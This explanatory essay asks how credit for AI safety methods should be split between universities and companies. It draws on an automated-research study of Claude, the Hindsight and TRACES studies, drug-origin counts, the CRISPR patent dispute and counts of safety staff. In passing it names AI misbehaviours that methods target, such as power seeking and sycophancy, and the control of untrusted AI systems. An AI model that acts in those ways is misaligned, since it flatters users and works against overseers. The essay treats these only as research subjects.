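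For the comparison, 28 researchers supplied 30 ideas covering seven of the ten kinds of misbehaviour. They averaged 2.5 years' experience in AI safety, and each had written a paper on at least one of the ten. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea, which Chen and colleagues then implemented and tested. Claude's best method beat the best human idea on all seven kinds of misbehaviour, after 6.4 hours on average.

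The people were at a serious disadvantage because they couldn't test and improve their ideas. On three of the seven, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on general abilities, but some might have worked after a few corrections. Claude's result was also the best of about 150 attempts, so luck probably raised its score. For these reasons, Chen and colleagues see this as evidence that AI can supply many promising methods for people to refine, rather than as a direct comparison.

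The difference in cost is still large. Each copy of Claude cost about $4 an hour and each researcher $150. Five copies running for 6.4 hours would cost about $130, compared with up to $1,200 for one human idea. Neither figure includes the cost of the chips used to train the small models or of building the tests.

Starting from a human idea didn't help Claude either, as the 30 runs that began with one did about as well as the 30 in which Claude chose its own direction. But Claude could read decades of published research in both kinds of run, and its methods relied heavily on that research. Of the methods for reducing power seeking, 95% used preference optimization, mostly DPO. Of those for sycophancy, 98% built on an earlier approach to training with synthetic data. In a separate test on sycophancy, removing the literature review reduced the best score from 29.4% to 20.7% of the possible improvement,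 although this was a single run.

Scaling may also get cheaper. In an early trial, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. But the unfinished model had already had some alignment-related training, and Sonnet 5 was optimizing for that same audit, so the result is less impressive than the scores suggest. The trial also required access to the unfinished model, which outsiders didn't have.

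### Past and future originators

If an idea now costs $130, future originators may deserve much less credit. In the worked example, another group would have taken 9 months to have the idea, so the originators received 90 units. If automated researchers would have found it within a week, the originators' credit falls to about 2 units. The company keeps its 30 units if scaling is as hard as before, so its share rises from a quarter to more than 90%.

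Past originators should keep nearly all their credit, because the cost of replacing their work has to be measured at the time they did it. When Stanford researchers published DPO in 2023, nobody could have paid Claude to find it instead. Similarly, a programmer who wrote a program in the 1990s doesn't lose credit because a language model can now write the same one. Automated researchers that rely on DPO are further evidence of its value.

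Cheap automated research limits how long the world would have waited for an idea. An idea published in 2024 might otherwise have gone undiscovered for 20 years, but if automated researchers would have found it in 2027, its originators brought it forward by only three years. This limit makes little difference to ideas that somebody else was about to publish, but it could substantially reduce the credit for recent ideas that nobody else was pursuing. It applies only if automated researchers could have found the idea without reading the original paper or anything based on it, which is difficult to test now that the paper is available.

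The $130 may also understate how hard future originators will be to replace. Claude was working on problems that people had already defined and built tests for, and the study doesn't show that it could have identified those problems itself. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much alignment research involves vague tasks that are hard to check, so automated research could look convincing and still contain serious errors that nobody notices. An idea with such an error doesn't replace a sound one, however little it cost to produce. Running more copies of the model might not help much, because they tend to choose the same methods and might all make the same mistake. They might therefore be less able to confirm one another's results than Merton's independent discoverers were.

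## What happened when other fields traced useful results to their sources?

Estimating a replacement cost means imagining a history that never happened. Researchers in other fields have instead traced finished products back through the work that led to them. This method is less objective than it sounds. Two such studies of technology reached nearly opposite answers, and so did two studies of medicines. In both cases, much of the difference came from rules the researchers had chosen before they started counting.

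### Missiles, video recorders and the pill

In 1965 the US Department of Defense began investigating how much its newest weapons depended on recent research. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering reported the results in *Project HINDSIGHT* (1969). Teams of scientists and engineers studied 20 weapons systems and other major pieces of equipment, including the Polaris missile, a howitzer and a navigation satellite. Each team looked for science or technology that the system's predecessor had not used. It asked the designers where they had got each advance, then asked the people they named, and continued until it reached the originator.

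The teams counted *events*, meaning a new idea together with the work that first tested it. They documented 710 and estimated that a more thorough search would have found two or three times as many. They classed 91% as technology and 9% as science, and even the science nearly always had a practical purpose. Only about two events (0.3%) came from undirected research, done only to extend knowledge.

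The National Science Foundation, which funds much of America's undirected research, commissioned *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968). The study traced five innovations to their scientific origins and found that about 70% of the key events were "non-mission" research, done with no particular application in mind.

| | Hindsight | TRACES |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | Department of Defense | National Science Foundation |
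| Sample | 20 weapons systems and other military equipment | Magnetic ferrites (used in computer memory), the video tape recorder, the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope, and matrix isolation (a laboratory technique) |
| What counted | Advances that the predecessor had not used | Key events in the innovation's history |
| How far back | Usually to 1945, and to 1935 for some science | As far as the 1850s |
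| Share of events from research with no practical aim | 0.3% | About 70% |

The difference in look-back periods explains only part of the gap between TRACES and Hindsight. At least three-quarters of the non-mission events in TRACES happened 15 to 20 years or more before the innovation. For every 100 events in TRACES, a shorter look-back would have left 14 to 18 non-mission events and at most 30 of other kinds. Non-mission research would still have made up about a third of the remaining events, roughly a hundred times its share in Hindsight.

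Much of the remaining difference probably comes from Hindsight's comparison of weapons with their predecessors. If an old missile and its replacement both relied on Newton's laws, Hindsight gave Newton no credit. Fewer than 16% of the technological events drew on science done after 1935. The others applied nineteenth-century theory, came from trial and error, or were inventions that needed no scientific explanation. Weapons designers used plenty of science, but most of it was old enough for both generations of weapon to share.

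The choice of samples shifted the results in the same direction. Hindsight's investigators chose weapons with comparable predecessors wherever they could, so they mostly studied improvements. A better howitzer required only five to seven events, one of which concerned welding aluminium. The electron microscope was a new kind of instrument, and much more of its history therefore counted as new.

Hindsight also gave every event the same weight. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering defended this with the example of the transistor, which would have been of little use in a missile's guidance computer if the other parts had still been large and leaky and the power had come from lead batteries. That argument is reasonable for one missile, where each part depends on the others, but weaker for the whole economy, where the transistor mattered far more than a better way of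 welding a howitzer. The project had also planned an index of the value gained per dollar of research but never produced one, partly because the advances in a weapon reinforced each other. Lewontin found the same difficulty with genes and environment.

Each sponsor got an answer that suited it. The Department of Defense had paid directly for 85% of the events in its study, and concluded that it could not rely on anyone else to supply the knowledge it needed. That doesn't make either study dishonest. Hindsight's report warns readers against using it to judge the value of science as a whole, though the warning is much harder to remember than the 0.3% figure. The report also says that people who knew nothing of wave mechanics could hardly have invented the transistor.

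The division of credit for RLHF depends just as much on the starting date, even when every fact is accurate. Of the seven ingredients listed earlier, four first came together at OpenAI and DeepMind in 2017 or later, so companies get all the credit in a count that starts in 2017. Starting in 2008 adds two ingredients from universities, which makes their share a third. Starting in 1952 adds Bradley and Terry's formula and raises the share from outside the companies to three in seven.

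Neither kind of tracing can easily count education. Hindsight's investigators found that more than 90% of the contributors they identified had degrees in science or engineering, and suggested that the benefits of undirected research come largely through what students learn. A count of events would give no credit to a university for training half of an AI company's safety team.

### A tenth of new drugs, or all of them

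Two studies of American medicines differ in a similar way. In 2011, Ashley Stevens and colleagues counted the drugs discovered by public-sector institutions, which included universities, research hospitals, non-profit institutes and government laboratories. They credited an institution only if it had created intellectual property specific to the drug, alone or with others, and a company had then obtained the rights. By this rule, the public sector discovered 9.3% of the drugs in applications approved between 1990 and 2007. Its share was about twice as high among those that regulators gave priority review, which is meant for drugs likely to improve significantly on existing treatments.

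In 2018, Ekaterina Cleary and colleagues searched the medical literature for papers about 210 new drugs approved between 2010 and 2016 and about each drug's target, the molecule in the body that it acts on. The US National Institutes of Health had funded some of this research for every drug. More than 90% of the money had gone to research on the targets rather than on the drugs themselves.

Suppose a publicly funded biologist discovers a protein involved in a disease, and 20 years later a company invents and patents a molecule that blocks that protein. Under Stevens's rule, the public sector gets no credit for the drug, while under Cleary's, the drug counts as one that public research contributed to. The two results are compatible because Stevens looked at who invented the product, while Cleary looked at whether public money supported any of the knowledge behind it.

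Cleary's rule is too broad to distinguish one drug from another. The National Institutes of Health fund so much of biology that a drug with no publicly funded research behind it would be surprising, and the count doesn't show whether the company's chemists used any particular paper. Stevens's rule distinguishes better between drugs, but it leaves out general laboratory methods that made whole classes of drugs possible, because nobody developed those methods for a specific product.

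If we applied the equivalent of Cleary's rule to AI safety, we would find academic work behind every method discussed so far, including GRAM, which has precursors in research from 1992. Under the equivalent of Stevens's rule, a method would count only if a university had invented the particular method that a company adopted. DPO would qualify because it came from Stanford. Sparse autoencoders would be hard to classify because companies changed the training so much before using them on their largest models.

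### The law's version of idea and scaling

Stevens's rule depends on knowing who invented a product, which patent law often decides. American law has long distinguished *conception*, having the invention in mind, from *reduction to practice*, which usually means making it and showing that it works. An inventor can also reduce an invention to practice by filing a patent application that describes it fully enough.

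The Patent Trial and Appeal Board's *Decision on Priority* (2026) quotes the usual definition of conception, "a definite and permanent idea of the complete and operative invention". A promising suggestion is not enough, because the idea must be clear enough that someone with ordinary skill in the field could carry it out without extensive research or experimentation. Under the older American rules, the first party to reduce an invention to practice got the patent, unless a rival could prove it had conceived the invention earlier and then worked on it with reasonable diligence.

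Those rules still apply to old applications. Knobbe Martens' *One Battle After Another* explains that newer ones depend on the filing date, under a system that took effect in 2013. Disputes over who thought of an invention first are therefore becoming rare, but one of the last is also one of the most important.

### Who did what with CRISPR?

Many bacteria defend themselves with a system called CRISPR, in which strands of RNA guide a protein, often Cas9, to a matching stretch of DNA, and the protein cuts it. Researchers saw that they could use this to edit genes. For medicine and farming, it would have to work in eukaryotic cells, which have a nucleus and make up all plants and animals.

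The Federal Circuit's *Regents of the University of California v. Broad Institute, Inc.* (2025) sets out what each side did in 2012. Jennifer Doudna and Martin Jinek at the University of California, Berkeley, working with Emmanuelle Charpentier and others, joined the two natural guide RNAs into a single molecule, which simplified the CRISPR system. On 1 March, Jinek sketched the system in his notebook, with a label for DNA in a mammalian cell. In June the group announced that the system could cut DNA at a chosen place in a test tube.

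Feng Zhang, at the Broad Institute, learned of the single-guide design on 26 June. He immediately planned to try it in eukaryotic cells, using a version of Cas9 he had designed and techniques he says he already had. According to Zhang, he had edited the DNA of mouse cells by the end of July. He sent his results to *Science* on 5 October, and the Board accepted that Broad had a working invention by that date.

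The California group was running its own tests over the same months. In August a collaborator found that one of about 30 fish embryos had no eyes, the result expected from successful editing, but such mutations "might be unspecific", according to a later slide. A test on human cells the same month looked "very exciting" to Doudna. Two students then repeatedly failed to reproduce the result, and by 11 October she and Jinek suspected that the guide RNA's design might be at fault. Doudna says that one of the students reported success on 29 October, 24 days after Zhang submitted his paper.

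In 2022 the Board awarded priority to Broad because it decided that the California side had not fully conceived the invention before Broad made it work. The Board relied heavily on the doubts in the scientists' emails. By Wilson Sonsini's count, the case affects 14 applications on the California side, and 13 patents and one application on Broad's.

The Federal Circuit set aside the finding on conception in May 2025. White & Case's *Federal Circuit Clarifies Standard for Patent Conception in Ongoing CRISPR Dispute* identifies the Board's central mistake as requiring the inventors to know that their invention would work. They needed more than a "general hope", but not certainty. The court told the Board to consider whether a person of ordinary skill could have completed the invention, whether other laboratories had succeeded, and whether the methods used were routine. It also upheld the finding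 that California's first two patent applications did not adequately describe editing in eukaryotic cells.

The Board reconsidered and reached the same result on 26 March 2026. It read the court's ruling as an instruction to weigh all the evidence, including the scientists' doubts and failures. The Board reasoned that adapting the system to eukaryotic cells was neither routine nor predictable, according to Mondaq's *PTAB Reaffirms Broad's Priority In CRISPR-Cas9 Interference*. In *The Decision on Priority*, Noonan (2026) criticizes the Board for deciding without an oral hearing despite the court's sharply worded opinion. The California side filed a notice of appeal in May 2026.

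### How complete was the idea?

The quick success of other laboratories is good evidence for California, because it suggests that editing eukaryotic cells with the system may have taken only ordinary skill. Five outside groups, including Zhang's, reported doing so between July and December 2012, and California says they had all learned of the system from its June presentation or paper.

But these were expert groups, and the California side had struggled with the same step. Luciano Marraffini, who discussed the design with Zhang by phone on 26 June, testified that using it was "just a matter of trying it", which California can quote to argue that its idea was complete. In the same answer he said Zhang had the expertise to make it work in eukaryotic cells, which Broad can quote to argue that Zhang's contribution took unusual skill.

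Broad's contribution looks small when measured by the time it saved. Zhang's results did not appear in print until January 2013, so the California group had not read them when it reached its own result in October. If Zhang's account is right, he was about three months ahead, and some of the other laboratories would have filled the gap too. The value of the June announcement is harder to estimate. Zhang says he already knew the system's three natural components by then, so he might have edited cells without the single-guide design, though perhaps later or less easily.

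Patent law gives priority to only one side, but it can treat a difficult step as a separate invention. In an earlier case between the same parties, the Board held that claims to using CRISPR in eukaryotic cells covered a separate invention from claims that didn't specify a setting. The Federal Circuit agreed in 2018, which ended the case without a decision on who came first. The same approach might settle some arguments about credit in AI safety. People could credit Conjecture with showing that sparse autoencoders recover features from artificial data, and Anthropic with making them work on Claude 3 Sonnet, without deciding which of them "invented sparse autoencoders".

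The Nobel committee gave the 2020 chemistry prize to Charpentier and Doudna, but not Zhang, for developing a method of genome editing. The patent office has so far favoured Broad. The two decisions are compatible because the two bodies were judging different things. The Nobel committee was choosing whom to honour for the method in general. Morrison Foerster's *Federal Circuit Vacates and Remands in Long-Pending Dispute over CRISPR IP* (2025) describes the Board's question as which party first invented a single-guide system for editing the genes of eukaryotic cells.

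### Applying these lessons to AI safety

The ordinary-skill test transfers well to AI safety. If a competent engineer could read a paper and make the method work on a large model by routine means, most of the inventing was finished when the paper came out. If scaling required further research, the company was a co-inventor. Inoculation prompting is close to the first case because it mainly adds a line of text, though small changes in wording could spoil it. Sparse autoencoders are closer to the second because OpenAI had to change the training to keep most of the features in its large autoencoders from going dead. The training method that Claude found on a small model would not count as a complete conception, because it brought no clear improvement on Claude Sonnet 4.

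The evidence for applying the test to AI safety would be worse. In the CRISPR case, lawyers could question scientists under oath and read their notebooks and emails, and the two sides still disagree about what the record proves. AI safety researchers seldom patent their methods, so nobody is likely to collect such records of their work. The dates on their papers and forum posts usually show who published first but not who was close behind.

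Long look-back periods matter less for AI safety because the field moves faster. Hindsight found that research directed at a specific problem took about nine years to be used in a weapon, and that some undirected research took 20 years or more. A 20-year limit would cover even RLHF's fourteen-year history, except for the 1952 formula.

Comparing each product with its predecessor would be much more misleading for AI than it was for weapons. Companies now replace their models every few months, and a new model usually keeps most of the last one's safety training. A Hindsight team comparing two successive versions of Claude would credit only what had changed between them. If both versions used human feedback in the same way, the people who developed that technique would get no credit, however much the models depended on it.

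The list of successes would be the hardest part of these studies to reproduce for AI safety. Regulators had reviewed evidence that each new drug worked before Stevens or Cleary counted it, and Hindsight's teams could at least compare a torpedo with the one it replaced. AI safety has no equivalent of drug approval. Researchers who traced methods back from deployed models would depend on what companies disclose, and would include methods that nobody has shown to be beneficial. Their count could still be useful if they published the list, the starting date and the counting rule before they began, then repeated the count with a different starting date. If a university's share stayed at about a third with both dates, readers could have some confidence in it, but if it went from nothing to 43%, it would mostly reflect the choice of date.

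## Can the credits be added up into totals for universities and companies?

To total the contributions of universities and companies, someone would have to apply the same starting date and counting rule to every safety method and assign every researcher to one side. Several people have tried something like this for AI safety, usually by counting researchers or papers. Their figures help show that the work is not nearly all done in one place, but none of them supports a firm split between universities and companies.

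### Academics who help by accident

In *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* (2020), Gavin Leech challenged the belief that hardly anyone was working on AI safety. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours, for example, had estimated in 2017 that fewer than 100 people in the world were trying to make AI safe. Leech thought such counts missed academics whose research was useful for safety, whether or not they had safety in mind.

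He compared a focused group with an adjacent one. People in the focused group worked explicitly on keeping very advanced AI under control, and most had ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources. The adjacent group consisted of academics in neighbouring fields, such as research on making AI systems more reliable or easier to understand.

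Leech estimated that 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists were working on AI. He then multiplied by the share of their work that was relevant to the safety of very advanced systems:

relevant share = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

Here *C* is the share of AI research that aims to make systems more capable, and *S* is the share that aims to make today's systems safe. *CS* is the fraction of capabilities research that also helps make today's systems safe, and *SL* is the fraction of safety research on today's systems that will also help with very advanced AI.

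Leech put his own guesses in a separate model and warned that none of the four values was obvious. As an example with invented values, if *C* is 70% and the other three are 10% each, the relevant share is 1.7%. With 90,000 academics, that is equivalent to 1,530 people. Leech assumed that adjacent work was 80% less effective than focused work, which reduces the total to 306. For comparison, he found 94 people who had posted on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical safety research, since late 2018, and about 110 researchers in a review of the field's work in 2019. Lists with looser criteria included several hundred people.

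*SL* appears in both halves of the formula, so the answer is proportional to it. If only 1% of work on today's safety carries over to very advanced AI, the answer falls from 306 to 31. Safety researchers also disagree about *SL* more than about any other value. Leech acknowledged that the academic contribution would be close to zero if current and future systems turned out to have different kinds of problems.

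As a check, he looked for academic work that had already proved useful. His list includes:

- AIXI (2000), a mathematical description of an ideal learning agent
- Gödel machines (2003), programs that rewrite themselves only after proving that the change is an improvement
- inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what somebody wants from how they behave
- imitation learning
- active learning, especially Knox and Stone's TAMER and later work on learning rewards
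- empowerment (2005), a measure of how much control an agent has over its surroundings
- adversarial training (2015), which trains a model on inputs designed to fool it
- Michael Wooldridge's work on how groups of agents interact

Leech was confident that academia's contribution was notable, but he was not confident in his figures, and he wrote that the model's averages "are not to be trusted". He noted that intellectual impact doesn't rise in proportion to the number of people. He also left out non-technical fields and the value of senior academics as teachers, which made the academic total too low. He declared a conflict of interest because he was a PhD student. Reviewing the post later, he concluded that "the numbers are wrong and the argument is sound".

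### Seventy per cent of the value

Buck Shlegeris, who later helped found the non-profit Redwood Research, replied that focused work had probably supplied about 70% of the value. He gave Leech's view of the relative contributions roughly a 30% chance of being right. He thought the core problems need sustained attention and that people trying to do something else will rarely solve them.

Shlegeris pointed out that giving focused researchers a 70% share implies a much bigger discount than Leech's 80%. With the invented values above and 110 focused researchers, Leech's discount gives the adjacent academics 74% of the total. For them to have only 30%, each hour of their work would have to be about 97% less effective. Another commenter thought that working on a relevant topic without safety in mind might reduce useful output by as little as 10% or as much as 98%. In the invented example, a 10%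 reduction leaves 1,377 researchers' worth of work, and a 98% reduction leaves 31.

Neither Leech nor Shlegeris had measured the value of the work. Leech agreed that weighting by value would be better than counting people, and asked whether anyone knew of a review that did it. Shlegeris's best evidence came from Leech's post, which listed nine academic contributions from two decades and then two focused ones from 2019 alone that seemed more important. Leech answered that the nine were only examples he had happened to see.

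The 70% assigned to focused work includes work at universities as well as companies. Leech counted both the safety teams at DeepMind and OpenAI and university centres such as Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute as focused, and guessed that perhaps a third of focused work took place at universities. One of the two important contributions he listed from 2019, Eric Drexler's report on AI as a collection of services, came from the Oxford institute. If a third of the focused 70% belongs to universities, and the remaining 30% is all academic, universities supplied about 53% of the value. Shlegeris's estimate sounds unfavourable to academia, but it is compatible with universities having contributed more than everyone else combined.

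Adding the contributions at all is also a problem because, as another commenter on Leech's post observed, some areas of safety research can replace each other but others are all necessary. Debate between AI systems and other ways of helping people supervise them may be substitutes, so neglecting one of them may matter little. But a safe system needs both the right goals and reliability under unusual conditions, so a large total for work on one can't make up for a lack of the other.

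### Eighty company papers

In September 2024, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, published a count of company research. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, found 80 papers on safe AI development from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024. They gave each paper a single category:

| Category | Papers |
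|---|---|
| Improving human feedback | 31 |
| Interpretability | 19 |
| Robustness | 10 |
| Testing for dangerous capabilities | 9 |
| Power-seeking | 3 |
| Honesty | 3 |
| Safety by design | 2 |
| Unlearning | 2 |
| Deliberately flawed models for study | 1 |
| Interactions between AI systems | 0 |
| Controlling untrusted AI systems | 0 |

Delaney and colleagues wanted to help funders avoid duplicating what companies were doing. They expected safety by design, deliberately flawed models, and interactions between AI systems to progress slowly without outside support, because companies had published little on them and had weak incentives to do more. This is useful evidence about replaceability, since outsiders who work on areas companies neglect are less likely to duplicate their work. It doesn't show the companies' share of all safety research, because the count includes no university papers.

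Readers nevertheless used the count to argue about shares of safety research. Zach Stein-Perlman (2024) posted the *IAPS* count on the forum LessWrong, where Bogdan Ionut Cirstea called it quite strong evidence that most safety research came from outside the leading companies. When Stein-Perlman asked how it showed this, Cirstea answered that 90 papers (the count was actually 80) was a tiny number, and that he wouldn't be surprised if outsiders had published more than that on unlearning alone.

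Ryan Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, replied that counting papers was a poor way to settle the question. He thought outside research looked competitive with the companies' research and had probably produced more "differential safety progress", which usually means progress on safety relative to progress on capabilities. Lukas Finnveden pointed out that this could be true even if companies did far more safety research than outsiders, as long as they also did even more to advance capabilities. Greenblatt clarified that he had meant only research intended to help with safety, weighted by quality, and that using the word "differential" was probably a mistake.

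Greenblatt's claim is plausible, but like Shlegeris's 70%, it rests on an overall impression. He works on controlling untrusted AI systems, an area where the IAPS count includes no company papers, so he may have had an unusually clear view of what outsiders were adding. "Outside the companies" also includes non-profits such as his own, so even if he is right, universities might have made only a small part of the outside contribution.

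The count was incomplete. Arthur Conmy, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, estimated that it missed about half of the company's interpretability output. He listed three missing papers, including the one on gated sparse autoencoders by Rajamanoharan and colleagues. Delaney explained that the search covered only papers on the companies' websites and papers with certain keywords in the title. He declined to add the three because that would have treated the companies inconsistently. He had also used each company's own definition of a paper, so some of Anthropic's informal updates counted while Google DeepMind blog posts of similar quality did not.

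### Counts of staff

More recent headcounts give no clearer answer. In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, Stephen McAleese (2025) estimated that the equivalent of 604 full-time staff were doing technical safety research, double his 2022 estimate of about 300. Sorted by employer, his list has more people in university groups (about 130) than at four companies that build AI models (90). The other 380 or so are mostly at non-profits, start-ups and the UK's AI Security Institute.

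McAleese estimated each number by looking at team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work, then making what he called an intuitive guess. Commenters were surprised by how few people he had counted at Anthropic and Google DeepMind. One noticed that he had always revised earlier years upward and suggested that he might be missing another 50% to 100%. Historical comparisons are even less reliable, because his model assumes that an organisation has had its present number of staff since it was founded, which gives DeepMind 30 safety researchers in 2010.

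The definition of safety research affects the totals more than these errors do. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that there are 500 post-training staff. If half of them work at the four companies, and McAleese hadn't already counted them, including them raises the companies' total from 90 to 340, far ahead of the universities. Whether to include them depends largely on whether today's descendants of RLHF count as safety research or product development.

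Counting a company's publications raises similar problems. For *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Lennart Finke had a language model classify the titles of 378 papers and posts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The share about safety appeared to be falling at Anthropic and rising at OpenAI. But a commenter pointed out that Anthropic puts many of its safety posts on a separate website, which Finke had not searched. Another explained that companies seldom publish the research that makes their best models more capable, so the share of their publications about safety is a poor measure of how they divide their effort.

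### Whose researchers are they?

Even a perfect list of contributions would not settle which institution should get credit for each one. Eastwood reported in 2023 that about 70% of people with a PhD in AI took jobs in industry, compared with 20% two decades earlier. When they publish at a company, the company usually gets the credit, although a university trained them for years. For instance, Sam Bowman's alignment group at New York University closed in 2024, and Arb Research lists Bowman as the head of a safety team at Anthropic.

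People also move from companies to non-profits. Jacob Hilton left OpenAI and now runs the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit. According to Transformer, the founder and several researchers of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, came from leading AI companies. Others hold two posts at once. Arb Research includes Roger Grosse among Anthropic's safety researchers, but he is also a professor at the University of Toronto.

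Joint projects are just as hard to assign. Under the IAPS rule, a company gets credit for a whole paper if the paper appears on its website or if the first author works there. Anthropic presented GRAM on its own site, so it would get full credit, although most of the team worked at AE Studio. Fractional authorship would give most of that credit to AE Studio, but it requires each person to have a single employer. Fellowships make that difficult, because an Anthropic fellow may be a doctoral student who uses the company's computing and advice for a few months and then returns to a university.

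A researcher's employer may not be the one paying for the research. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, has spent more than $205 million since January 2024 on groups concerned with advanced AI. According to Transformer, which Coefficient Giving also funds, the money went to universities, non-profits and individuals. Companies also pay for outside research. Arb Research lists the funder of inoculation prompting as "most of the industry", although one of the two teams that published the idea came from universities, a government institute and a non-profit.

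In an invented example, a university and a company have produced four methods between them, and everybody agrees on what each is worth.

| Method (invented) | Value | Employer at publication | Place of training | Funder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | Company | University | Company |
| B | 25 | University | University | Company |
| C | 20 | Company | Company | Company |
| D | 15 | University | Company | University |
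| **University's total** | | **40** | **65** | **15** |
| **Company's total** | | **60** | **35** | **85** |

The company comes out ahead if credit goes to the researchers' employer, and far ahead if it goes to whoever funded the work. The university comes out ahead if credit goes to the place where the researchers trained. If each institution used the rule that suited it best, the university would claim 65 units and the company 85, for a total of 150 when there are only 100 to divide.

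Adding up counterfactual credits can also give too low a total. The three companies that scaled sparse autoencoders were easy to replace one at a time but hard to replace as a group, so the sum of their separate credits would understate what companies contributed. Estimating a sector's total requires asking what would have happened without the whole sector, which means imagining a world much less like ours than one missing a single laboratory.

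### The projects that failed

Totals that count only successful methods leave out the money and time each sector spent on ideas that didn't work. Suppose universities fund 40 small projects at $500,000 each and companies fund 10 large ones at $2 million each. Each sector spends $20 million and gets four useful methods, so each success costs $5 million. Someone who traced only the eight successes would find that universities had spent $2 million on theirs and companies $8 million, and might conclude that universities were four times as efficient.

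Failures are hard to find because organisations announce projects when they start and often say little when they stop. Leech wrote that about half of the research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, had been on an agenda for making machine learning safe. A commenter replied that MIRI had never done much of this work because the main researchers had left. Rob Bensinger of MIRI confirmed this and added that the remaining staff mostly hadn't found the problems tractable enough to focus on. Leech had relied on an old announcement, although the lead researcher had since published an explanation of why she was no longer working on the agenda.

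Arb Research tries to track unsuccessful work, and lists Google DeepMind's negative results on sparse autoencoders among that team's 2025 outputs. But it admits that it mostly captures problems already clear enough to write a paper about. It probably misses both academics' vague early ideas and companies' cancelled training runs, and there is no good way to tell which sector loses more credit.

### Ideas that started in companies

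Companies have produced ideas as well as scaling up those from universities, which may make totals harder to calculate. Adversarial examples are one case. In 2013, Christian Szegedy at Google and his colleagues, most of them at Google or New York University, showed that a change too small for a person to notice could make an image classifier give the wrong answer. In a paper for a 2015 conference, three Google researchers then described a quick way to produce such images and used them in training, which made the classifier harder to fool.

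Universities did much of the work that followed. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner at the University of California, Berkeley, built stronger attacks that defeated defences other people had thought secure. Aleksander Madry's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology gave adversarial training its standard mathematical form:

minimize over θ: the average of [max L(θ, x + δ, y), with δ no larger than ε]

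Here *x* is an image, *y* is its correct label, θ stands for the model's weights, and *L* measures its error. An attacker looks for the small change δ to the image, no larger than ε, that makes the error as large as possible. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce that worst-case error. The group showed that searching for δ more thoroughly, in many small steps, produced models that withstood much stronger attacks.

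So a company team described the problem and an early remedy, and academics then made the remedy more reliable. But this account would change if it started earlier, because university researchers had studied ways of fooling spam filters since 2004, and a group led from the University of Cagliari published similar attacks on image classifiers in 2013. Leech listed adversarial training as an academic contribution and dated it to 2015, the year of the Google paper.

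Interpretability raises the same difficulty. A commenter on *The role of academia in AI Safety* argued that Chris Olah and his colleagues at OpenAI and Anthropic had made a disproportionate share of the progress on *mechanistic* interpretability, the study of the steps a model takes to reach its answer. The post's writer replied that the most important advances in interpretability more broadly had come from universities, and named SHAP and LIME, popular tools for estimating how much each part of an input affected a model's decision. Both claims can be true because they concern different fields. A commenter on Leech's post doubted that more than a tenth of academic work on explaining AI decisions helped anyone understand how models work inside, so he would presumably have sided with the companies.

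Academics have since taken up the kind of interpretability research that companies do. McAleese counts 12 people in David Bau's interpretability group at Northeastern University, and Transformer reports that student demand drew some academic language researchers into mechanistic interpretability. Most of these academics also depend on software that began in industry. Eastwood notes that Meta and Google originally developed PyTorch and TensorFlow, which many academics use to build and train neural networks. Counting tools as contributions would give Meta and Google a share of the credit for a great many university experiments, and counting education would give universities a share of the credit for nearly everything AI companies have done.
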